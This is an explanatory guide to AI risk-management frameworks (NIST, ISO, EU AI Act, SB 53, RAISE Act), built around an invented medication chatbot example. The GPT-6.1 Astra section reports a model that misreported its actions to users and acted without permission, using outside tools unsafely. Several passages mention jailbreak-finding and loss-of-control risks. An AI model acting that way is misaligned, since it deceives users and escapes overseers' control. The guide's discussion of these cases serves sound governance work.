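# Planning and documenting risk-reduction strategies for deployed AI models

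## Risk-reduction strategies and the frameworks that require them

A risk-reduction strategy for a deployed AI model is a set of decisions about how to reduce the harm the model does in use, along with the people, money and dates those decisions require. Legislators, standards bodies and AI companies have all written rules that ask for such strategies. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, asks organisations to plan, prepare, implement and document "strategies to maximize AI benefits and minimize negative impacts", drawing on "input from relevant AI actors". This request appears under MANAGE 2 in *Manage*, a chapter of the online Playbook to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

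NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, issued in January 2023, divides AI risk work into four functions. Govern covers setting policies and assigning responsibility. Map covers identifying who will use a system, in what setting, and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing for those risks and tracking them, and Manage covers deciding how to respond and carrying out the response. The planning in MANAGE 2 therefore depends on earlier work, because a team cannot plan to reduce risks it has not identified. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) nevertheless leaves the order largely to the user and calls for organisations to repeat the functions.

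Each of the four verbs rules out a different failure. Planning means deciding beforehand what the organisation will do and what result it expects, so that a team cannot later claim that whatever happened was the aim. Preparing means getting the staff, tools and permissions in place. A company can plan a filter for dangerous outputs and then find that nobody is responsible for the code in which it has to run. NIST's suggested actions include checking that risk teams have the resources for their work. Implementing means getting the measure working on the live system, not only on a test copy. Documenting means leaving a record that someone who was not involved, such as a new colleague, a customer or a regulator, can check.

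The clause about input applies to all four verbs and is not a fifth step. NIST uses "AI actors" broadly, to include end users and affected communities as well as the people who build and run a system. It also recommends consulting independent experts in the relevant field. Such input is useful because a nurse, for example, may know that patients measure syrup in kitchen spoons, while an engineer who writes test questions in millilitres may never think of it.

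### Terms

NIST treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. From here on, risk has a narrower meaning that covers only bad consequences, combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk more loosely in its general risk standard, ISO 31000, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A company's objectives include its revenue and reputation, so a list of risks in ISO's sense can include both a lawsuit against the company and an injury to a user, and a strategy may reduce the risk of the lawsuit without reducing the risk of the injury.

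A developer builds and supplies a model, and a deployer puts it to use in a product or an organisation; one company can be both. A response (ISO calls it risk treatment) is a company's decision to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. A mitigation is a specific measure that lowers a risk, such as a filter on outputs or a limit on who gets access. A strategy is all the responses and mitigations that a company has chosen for a model, with their resources, people and dates. A plan puts the strategy in writing before the work starts, covering what the company will do, who will do it, by when and with what result. A record is produced during or after the work and shows what somebody did or what happened.

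These terms are easy to apply except in borderline cases. Accepting a risk is a response, so a strategy can include doing nothing, provided someone actually decided to. A notice telling users to ask a pharmacist is a mitigation only if it changes what some of them do. An engineering ticket that reads "switch on filter, 3 March" is part of the plan, while a server log of the answers the filter blocked on 4 March is a record. A closed ticket is harder to classify, because people close tickets for half-finished work.

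### A running example, and what changes after release

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company runs a chat service using a general-purpose model it built. Each month, users ask the model 1,000,000 questions about medication, and 0.2% of the answers, or 2,000, are unsafe. An answer counts as unsafe if following it could cause physical harm, such as from a wrong dose or a harmful drug interaction.

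The figure of 2,000 is a count of answers and not yet a measure of risk. The expected harm in a month is

N × p × h

where N is the number of questions, p the share of answers that are unsafe, and h the average harm that follows from an unsafe answer. The first two factors give 1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000. The third depends on how many users act on what they read and how badly it hurts them, and it can vary enormously from one answer to the next. Suppose that ten of the 2,000 answers could kill and the other 1,990 would at worst upset a stomach. A filter that removes 1,000 of the mild errors then halves the count of unsafe answers and leaves nearly all of the risk.

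If the company makes its model refuse every question about medication, it prevents the unsafe answers but also loses the 998,000 safe ones, and some users will go to worse sources. NIST puts benefits and negative impacts in the same sentence of MANAGE 2, so a planner who follows it has to weigh the benefits a measure would remove.

Before release, a developer has to test for such errors. If testers put 1,000 medication questions to the example's model, and each has a 0.2% chance of drawing an unsafe answer independently of the others, they can expect to find two. The chance that they find none is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 13.5%. After release, the same error rate produces about 67 unsafe answers a day. There is then plenty of evidence for anyone who looks for it, but if the company spends two weeks choosing between two filters, the model will give about 930 more unsafe answers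 in the meantime.

The available tools also change after release. Before release, the developer can retrain the model or postpone the launch with little effect on anyone outside the company. Once the model is in use, the quick options are to filter its outputs, change its standing instructions, restrict access, return to an earlier version or withdraw it, and each disrupts the service for people who rely on it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it has even fewer options, because copies run on machines it does not control.

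The conditions of use also change. NIST warns of drift, in which a system's performance and trustworthiness change during operation and can make harm more likely. If a new drug comes onto the market, or a newspaper recommends the chat service to elderly readers, the rate of 0.2% may no longer hold. NIST therefore asks for tests before deployment and regularly during operation, even if the results at launch were good.

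### Whom each framework binds

Whether a company must plan and document risk-reduction strategies depends on where it offers its model, how much computing power went into training it, what people use it for and, under several of the frameworks, whether the company has volunteered to follow them. The frameworks are described below as they stand in December 2026.

| Framework | Who has to follow it | Start | Force |
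|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Nobody; any organisation may adopt it | January 2023 | Voluntary |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Nobody; any organisation may adopt them | 2018 and 2023 editions | Guidance only |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose it | December 2023 | Voluntary; auditors can certify |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Law, with fines |
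| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Law, with fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, chiefly the large ones | 1 January 2026 | Law; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 | Law; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
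| Developers' safety frameworks | The company that wrote each one | From 2023 | Company policy, with some legal backing from SB 53 |

NIST says that the actions in its framework are not a checklist and that some users will choose among its categories. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses the framework while leaving out MANAGE 2. NIST's guidance carries more legal weight when lawmakers refer to it. A Texas AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026, for example, offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations and substantially comply with NIST's companion profile on generative AI.

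In December 2026 NIST (2026) released the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, a draft successor to the 2023 text, for public comment. The new name follows an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the statutory definition behind the term stays the same. NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework, so the 2023 wording remains the one to work from.

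ISO 31000 offers organisations general guidance on risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, adapts that guidance to AI. Both are advisory, so an auditor cannot certify a company against either. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, its term for the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to handle AI. These must include a documented process for treating AI risks. A customer who sees a certificate can conclude that the company in the example has a procedure for dealing with unsafe medication answers, but cannot tell from it whether the rate of those answers is 0.2% or 2%.

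#### The European Union

Article 9 of the EU AI Act is legally binding and comes closest to MANAGE 2 in its wording. It requires providers of high-risk systems to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. (The Act uses "provider" for both developers and companies that put a system on the market under their own name.) The requirement to "maintain" goes beyond the four verbs in NIST's sentence. The duty lasts for the AI system's whole life, and providers must take account of data from after the sale. The measures must also reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, to a level the provider judges acceptable.

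Most high-risk systems under the EU AI Act fall into one of two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and Annex I lists products that EU safety law already regulates and that may contain AI. The duties for Annex III uses were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most of Annex III. The date for AI in Annex I products is 2 August 2028, according to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*. This is consistent with the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026),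 in which the Act takes full effect in 2028.

Commentators with different aims agree that the amendments delayed the Act's requirements but changed little else. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Michael Cooper, the founder of AGLedger, wants providers to use the delay to prepare. According to Data Governance Signal, he argues that the duty to log events automatically starts later but is the same in substance. If they are right, a provider that sets up its risk management system now is unlikely to waste the work.

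Article 9 probably does not cover the medication answers in the example, because Annex III does not list general advice on medicines. It could cover a dosing tool that a firm builds for hospitals on the same model, since software with a medical purpose can count as a medical device and, through that classification, as a high-risk system. The duty might then fall on that firm and not on the model's developer. Mills notes that deployers take on a provider's obligations when they put their own brand on another company's system, modify it substantially or repurpose it for a high-risk use.

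Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", regardless of how the models are used. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Digital Omnibus did not delay enforcement of these duties. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and examine a model itself, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

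The 2,000 unsafe medication answers a month do not seem to amount to a systemic risk, though this is debatable. The Act's definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also get a dose wrong. It would be odd to regulate an error as a danger of advanced models when older models make it more often. However, the definition also includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, and a chat service that receives a million medication questions a month operates at scale.

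The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns Article 55 into detailed commitments. Signatories write a company-wide safety framework and give the AI Office a Model Report on the risks and mitigations of each model the article covers. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are mandatory, so Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, has to show compliance in some other way. Every signatory with a model covered by Article 55 must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Errors about medication are not on that list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health.

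#### The United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and explain in it how they take account of national and international standards, such as those from NIST and ISO. The statute counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to third parties, so use by the company's own staff does not count. However, large developers must also address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks.

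SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of certain ways, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The unsafe answers in the example could injure more than 50 people in a year without meeting this definition, because they are spread over thousands of separate conversations.

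Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The act closely follows the Californian model but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Several bills in Congress would place federal duties on frontier developers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

#### The developers' own frameworks

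Some developers had set rules for themselves before any of these laws applied. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At first, a company could rewrite or ignore its own framework and face only criticism. SB 53 now requires large developers subject to California law to follow the frameworks they publish and to explain any material change within 30 days. It also prohibits them from making false or misleading statements about their compliance.

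The statute prescribes the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the company, so a developer can limit its obligations by making few commitments. Because frameworks deal with severe risks, the company in the example would have to handle its medication errors under its ordinary product policies. The NIST and ISO texts fit that work best, but following them is voluntary.

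## Choosing a response to each risk and accepting what remains

Once a team has found a risk and estimated its size, someone has to decide what to do about it. In MANAGE 1.3, NIST lists four possible responses. A company mitigates a risk by making the harm less likely or less severe while keeping the service running. It transfers a risk by arranging for another party to bear some or all of the loss, usually through insurance or a contract. It avoids a risk by giving up the activity that would cause it, and accepts a risk by knowingly leaving it as it is. Most strategies combine several responses. The company in the example might filter out most wrong doses, insure itself against some claims and accept the errors that still get through.

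ISO 31000 has a longer list, with seven options for treating a risk. An organisation can decline to start or continue the activity, remove the source of the risk, change its likelihood, change its consequences, share it, retain it by informed decision, or take or increase it to pursue an opportunity. Removing the source, changing the likelihood and changing the consequences are all forms of mitigation. NIST's list doesn't include increasing a risk, but the option makes sense under ISO's definition of risk, which includes uncertainty about gains.

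Neither list gives an order for trying the options. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 9*, sets one for high-risk systems. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must add controls where appropriate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the hospital dosing tool, a design measure would be to calculate doses with a fixed formula instead of letting the model write them freely. A control would be to require a pharmacist's approval for any dose above a limit, and the information would include a manual listing the drugs the tool handles badly. The order makes sense because the formula works even when a nurse is tired, while the manual helps only those who have read it and remember it.

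| Response | Closest options in ISO 31000 | Place in Article 9(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Not starting or continuing the activity | Not named |
| Mitigate | Removing the source; changing the likelihood; changing the consequences | Design, then controls, then information |
| Transfer | Sharing the risk | Not named |
| Accept | Retaining the risk by informed decision | Allowed if the remaining risk is acceptable |
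| No counterpart | Taking or increasing the risk for an opportunity | Not named |

The words "technically feasible" replaced a stricter phrase. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, point out that the Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which did not allow them to stop because of cost. Article 9(3) of the final Act also limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If a hospital runs the dosing tool with too few nurses, the resulting danger to patients may fall outside the provider's duty.

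### Ranking the risks

No company can work on every risk at once. MANAGE 1.2 calls for organisations to prioritise risks by impact, likelihood, or available resources or methods. The size of a risk depends on its impact and likelihood, but to combine them a company has to decide how much worse one harm is than another.

In the running example, ten of the 2,000 unsafe answers each month could kill someone and 1,990 could upset a stomach. If users are equally likely to follow either kind, and the company counts a death as 10,000 times as bad as an upset stomach, the ten potentially fatal answers have a total weight of 100,000 and the other 1,990 have a total weight of 1,990, so the potentially fatal ones come first. The order reverses only if a death counts as less than 199 upset stomachs, and hardly anyone would defend that weighting. With less extreme harms, such as a week in hospital and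 a month of dizziness, the choice of weights can easily determine the ranking, so the company should write the weights down.

Many organisations use categories instead of numbers. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows signatories to express a risk as, for example, "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Such labels are quick to assign but can hide large differences. If "unlikely" covers chances from 1% to 10% and "high" covers 100 to 1,000 injuries, two risks with the same labels can have expected tolls of 1 and 100 injuries.

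The phrase "available resources or methods" in MANAGE 1.2 is riskier to apply. A simple filter may catch the mild errors, while nobody yet knows how to detect the ten lethal ones. A company that ranks by available methods will start with the mild errors, and may be right to, since the filter does some good immediately. But it should not then report that it put the mild errors first because they were the most serious. Keeping one list ordered by seriousness and another by the order of work makes it obvious when a serious risk has waited for months because it is hard to address.

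NIST also advises organisations to set their risk tolerance, meaning how much risk they are willing to bear, and to oversee systems more closely where that tolerance is low. Its suggested priorities include physical safety, harm to individuals and groups, legal liability and regulatory compliance. A company can therefore follow the advice and still rank legal liability above physical safety.

### Four cases that are hard to classify

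The hospital firm's contract with the model's developer might require the firm to pay any claims from injured patients. This transfers a financial risk from the developer to the firm, but patients are as likely to get a wrong dose as before. If risk means the likelihood and severity of harm, the contract itself does not reduce it. NIST suggests reviewing insurance policies, warranties and contracts for risk transfer, and such arrangements can reduce harm indirectly. A firm that has to pay for injuries may hire a pharmacist to check doses, and an insurer may insist on it. The pharmacist's check is a mitigation, and the company should list it separately and test it. The contract can also make harm more likely, because the developer is best able to retrain the model and now has less reason to do so.

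A warning label is harder to classify as mitigation or acceptance. Suppose the chat service adds "Check with a pharmacist" to all its answers about medication. If 5% of users check and the pharmacist catches every error, the label counteracts 100 of the 2,000 unsafe answers, which makes it a weak mitigation. If nobody checks, the label has no effect and the company has accepted the risk. Few users are likely to check, because only one answer in 500 is unsafe and users soon learn that the label usually accompanies good advice. The company can measure the label's effect by showing it to a random half of its users and counting how many in each half consult someone. Labeling only the answers that the system flags as doubtful would give users more reason to pay attention.

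Releasing a model only to vetted users avoids the risk to the general public and reduces the risk of the service as a whole, so it can be described as either avoidance or mitigation. The Code of Practice lists it as an example of a safety mitigation, which seems the better description as long as some users keep the service. If the company allows only pharmacists to ask about medication, and they ask 20,000 questions a month, the same error rate of 0.2% produces 40 unsafe answers instead of 2,000. Pharmacists will also recognise many of the errors. The model itself is no safer, because in the formula N × p × h, the number of questions (N) and the average harm (h) have fallen while the share of unsafe answers (p) has stayed the same. Most of the reduction would disappear if pharmacists shared their passwords.

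The last case is a risk that nobody made a decision about. Suppose an engineer notes in March that the model gives bad advice about a new blood thinner. The note sits in a queue, and in June a patient bleeds. If a manager had read the note and chosen to leave the problem alone, the patient would still have been harmed. But the manager would have had to give a reason and could have set a date to look again, and someone would now be accountable for the choice. Without such a decision, the company cannot claim afterwards that it accepted the risk. MANAGE 1.3 makes this situation more likely because it covers only risks that the organisation has deemed high priority. One remedy is to decide in advance to accept every known risk below a stated size until the next review.

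Outsiders often cannot tell an accepted risk from a neglected one. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported a September 2026 allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including some on loss of control. The allegation concerns publication, so OpenAI may have assessed the risk and decided on it internally, but someone who relies on published assessments cannot check.

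### A case of avoidance: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

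OpenAI avoided the risk to users by not releasing the model, but it gave up some benefit, since the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing long tasks unaided. Not releasing a model removes only part of the risk, because it can still do harm inside the company if staff use it. Jain seemed to have this in mind when she said that development should be safe both "in the company" and after shipping (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI also told Zeff that it would work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be more capable and for which it will have to choose a response again.

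Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had responded differently to another danger, choosing to mitigate it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI chose to prepare it for release with stronger safeguards.

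A company may release a model capable of sophisticated cyberattacks but hold back one that is careless about permissions, plausibly because the available controls fit the two problems differently. Filters and access limits can help stop criminals from misusing a capable model. They do less for an honest user whose model misreports what it has done, because that user relies on the model's own reports to notice problems.

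### What residual risk means

NIST has defined residual risk in two ways. Its 2023 framework document uses ISO's definition, the risk remaining after treatment, while MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The two definitions may give different totals.

Suppose that the 2,000 unsafe answers fall into three groups and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all are equally harmful.

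| Type of error | Unsafe answers a month before | Response | Unsafe answers a month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 1,200 | Mitigate: a filter catches 75% | 300 |
| Drug interaction | 600 | Accept | 600 |
| Unsafe in pregnancy | 200 | Transfer: insurance pays claims | 200 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,100 |

The risk remaining after treatment is 1,100 unsafe answers. If an "unmitigated" risk is one to which the company applied no mitigation, the sum of unmitigated risks is 600 + 200 = 800, which leaves out the 300 wrong doses that get past the filter. If the company then adds a poor filter that catches 1% of the interaction errors, the remaining risk falls from 1,100 to 1,094, but the sum of unmitigated risks falls from 800 to 200 because drug interactions now count as mitigated.

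Both definitions give 1,100 if we charitably take "unmitigated" to mean the unmitigated part of every risk. But NIST's explanation of MANAGE 1.4 favours the narrow reading, since it describes residual risks as those an organisation chooses to accept or transfer. Its suggested actions also mention risks "subject to minimal mitigation", which would add the interaction errors back to the total, since they have only a poor filter, but still leave out the 300 wrong doses. The definition in the framework document is safer to use, and it also covers new risks that a mitigation creates, such as a filter blocking a correct warning about an overdose.

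Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be judged acceptable. Both tests are necessary. If the company tolerates up to 700 unsafe answers of any one type and 1,000 in total, all three groups in the table pass individually, but the service as a whole fails. A company that tests only individual hazards could approve a large risk by splitting it into a dozen small ones.

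### The Code of Practice's rule for accepting risk

The Act does not say how much residual risk is acceptable. For the systemic risks of general-purpose models, the Code of Practice leaves the level to each signatory but prescribes how to set it. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must describe the model's capabilities and may also include its tendencies or estimates of risk. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The signatory must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four that every signatory must examine.

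A model at a high tier can still be acceptable if its mitigations are good enough. The signatory's safety framework has to describe in advance what mitigations each tier would require.

The signatory must also include a safety margin so that it doesn't approve a model that only just passes. The margin has to allow for growth in the model's capabilities after the tests, for tests that understate what it can do, and for mitigations that people get around or switch off. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. The medication example shows how part of it might be calculated. Suppose the company improves its filters and will accept at most 1,000 unsafe answers a month, or 0.1% of all answers. Testers check 10,000 answers and find eight unsafe ones, which suggests a rate of 0.08%, or 800 unsafe answers a month. But the true rate could be higher. If it were 0.144%, or about 1,440 a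 month, testers would still find eight or fewer about 5% of the time. If the company wants this upper estimate to stay below its limit, it can approve the service only if testers find four or fewer. This margin covers only chance in the sampling, not users who ask in ways the testers never thought of.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company's public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the Code, shows how a developer applies these rules. It sets three tiers for cyberattacks. At the lowest, the model offers no more than public sources do, or helps with known methods of attack. At the highest, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a general goal. OpenAI fixes in advance the test scores that suggest a model has reached a tier. As a safety margin, it has sometimes treated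 a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. But the final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. This is sensible when single tests mislead, but two reviewers could disagree about the same results, which makes the tiers less measurable than the scores suggest.

The document is weakest on harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and gives no tiers for it, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may be right about that, but the Code does not let signatories replace tiers with other criteria for this risk. Based on the public summary alone, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code's requirements. The full version, which the AI Office receives, may contain more.

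The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows a different weakness in tiers based only on capability. Jain complained about how the model behaved, and a model can start to deceive more often without becoming better at it. These tiers would miss that change. The Code allows signatories to include a model's tendencies in their tiers but does not require it.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it as necessary, and it must add mitigations and then repeat the whole assessment. Of NIST's four responses, this leaves avoidance, mitigation and a conditional form of acceptance, but not transfer, so a signatory cannot make an unacceptable risk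 acceptable by insuring against it. Developers make similar commitments in their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes among the policies' shared elements a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before mitigations are ready.

The duty not to proceed is strict, but the signatory itself decides when it applies. Measure 7.2 makes that decision easier to challenge by requiring the signatory to give the AI Office a detailed justification, explain how it reached the decision, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For the medication service, one might be a new drug that the filter does not recognise.

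### Telling others what remains

When a developer accepts a risk, other people often bear it. MANAGE 1.4 therefore calls for organisations to document the residual risks facing "downstream acquirers" (those who buy or build on the system) and end users. NIST suggests setting up procedures for disclosing these risks. It also suggests telling those downstream about the requirements for safe operation, the system's known limitations and the warning labels to use.

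How much this helps depends on the detail. If the developer tells the hospital firm that "the model may make mistakes", the firm learns nothing it can use. The developer could instead say that 0.11% of medication answers remain unsafe after filtering, that more than half of these concern drug interactions, and that no filter checks for interactions. The firm can then work out that 100,000 medication questions would produce about 110 unsafe answers, and it can add its own interaction checker. It may also find that its nurses ask harder questions than the public does, in which case the 0.11% figure underestimates its risk.

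A patient who receives the same figures can do much less with them. She cannot install a filter, and in an emergency she may not be able to wait for a pharmacist. Disclosure to end users therefore reduces harm less reliably than disclosure to firms. A developer may also treat disclosure as a transfer of the risk to the customer, even though the model still gives as many unsafe answers as before.

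### Accepting a risk that other people bear

A company that accepts 1,100 unsafe answers a month is accepting harm to other people, whereas the loss from a failed investment falls on its owners. The argument for letting a company accept that harm is roughly as follows.

1. Every general-purpose model carries some risk to others, so a developer who may never leave such a risk in place may never release a model.
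2. Withholding a model also costs people something. Without the chat service, users would lose 998,000 safe answers a month.
3. A developer may expose people to a risk without asking each of them if the risk is small, the developer has reduced it as far as it reasonably can, and those exposed can expect to gain more than they lose.
4. Someone has to judge whether a risk meets these conditions, and the developer knows the model best and controls it.
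5. The developer may therefore accept such a risk on behalf of the people who bear it.

It is hard to dispute that some risk is unavoidable and that withholding a model means losing its benefits. But these facts prove less than they might seem to, because a developer can often release a model in a narrower form. The real disagreements are about consent and who should judge whether the risk is acceptable.

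The objection from consent is that benefiting many people does not entitle a company to endanger someone who never agreed to the risk. Users accept the terms of service, but few know that ten answers in a million could kill. A person who asks one question a month has about a 1 in 8,300 chance each year of receiving such an answer. Others have agreed to nothing, such as a child whose father looks up a dose, or a pedestrian hit by a driver who was told by the chat service that he could drive safely on his sedative.

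Defenders can reply that societies routinely permit such risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and most people think this is fair because nearly everyone benefits from ambulances and delivery vans. On this view, fairness depends on whether each person exposed to the risk gains from the practice overall, regardless of what happens to them on a particular day. The child and the pedestrian may well gain overall, since they or their families will probably have medical questions of their own. Clear disclosure would also make the users' agreement more meaningful.

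The comparison with driving has limits, though. Legislatures set the rules of the road, and many countries make drivers carry insurance for the people they injure. A developer that sets its own acceptance criteria has neither legislation nor compulsory insurance behind them. The reply is weaker still for catastrophic risks. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the victims will include people who never used the model and could not opt out, and later benefits cannot compensate those who die. A small probability may not be enough to justify accepting the risk when billions of people are exposed.

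The objection from conflict of interest is that knowing the model best does not make the developer a good judge of which risks to accept, because the company receives the revenue from a release and bears only a fraction of the harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), these decisions are made and overseen within the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

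Acceptance criteria are one answer to this, because a limit fixed in advance is harder for a company to move as a launch date approaches. They help less if the company can rewrite them or if the final step is a judgment on all the evidence. Outside assessors are another answer. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from within, under rules that include disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Such assessors can correct a biased reading of the evidence, but unless they can also refuse a release, the company still makes the decision.

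Defenders of self-assessment can also point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI gave up shortly before launch at some commercial cost. This is evidence that a developer can decide against its immediate interest. But it is a single case, and it followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, when another misbehaving model might have hurt OpenAI more than a cancelled launch. The public would also be unlikely to hear about any close decisions that went the other way.

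The argument is therefore strongest for risks like the medication errors, where the people exposed mostly benefit, the company can measure the harm, and it can tell users what risk remains. For catastrophic risks, the argument works only if someone who does not profit from the release judges whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office could partly fill that role, since it receives the signatories' written justifications and can enforce the Act against them. However, the Code does not require the Office's approval before a release, so the developer still accepts the risk first and the Office reviews the decision afterwards.

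## What a written plan must contain

Once a company has chosen a response to each risk, it has to write the decisions down in a plan that other people can carry out and check. The plan names who will do the work and when it is due, so a reader can tell whether any of it is late. Several similar documents do not serve this purpose. A policy is a standing rule with no deadline, such as "we do not release models that give dangerous medical advice". A safety framework covers how a company assesses and reduces severe risks across all its models. A list of controls sets out measures, such as a filter or an age check, usually without the reasons for them or the names of the people who maintain them.

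Some documents are harder to classify as plans. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals alongside its framework. One goal, now in the archive of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, concerned the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past such safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic would judge this in a report comparing the two sets of findings, and it expressed only moderate confidence because the task was a research problem. It completed the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as public but not "hard commitments". This entry is still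 a plan because it has an action, a date and a test of success, although it lacks a named person and a budget.

### The elements of a plan

ISO 31000 has the fullest list of what a risk treatment plan should include: the reasons for the chosen options and their expected benefits, the people accountable for approving and carrying out the plan, the actions, the resources (with a reserve for contingencies), performance measures, constraints, reporting and monitoring, and planned start and finish dates.

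A plan should give the reasons for each measure so that a new manager can tell whether they still hold. It should also state the constraints, which are the limits within which the measure has to work. For example, a filter may read only English. Performance measures should describe results rather than work done, because a team can run all 500 tests it promised and find that its filter does not work.

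The AI rules ask for some of the same elements.

| Element in ISO 31000 | NIST's Playbook | Measure 1.1 of the EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and benefits | Partly: trade-offs and decisions about resources | Partly: reasons for the acceptance criteria and test points, not for each mitigation | Only for material changes to the framework |
| People accountable | Yes: teams for carrying out responses | Yes: division of responsibility | Partly: internal governance practices |
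| Actions | Yes | Yes, at a high level | Yes, as a general approach |
| Resources | Yes | No, though the Code covers them elsewhere | No |
| Performance measures | Partly: for the system, not for each mitigation | Partly: measurable risk tiers | Partly: a review of whether mitigations are adequate |
| Constraints | Partly: known limits of the system | Partly: assumptions behind forecasts | No |
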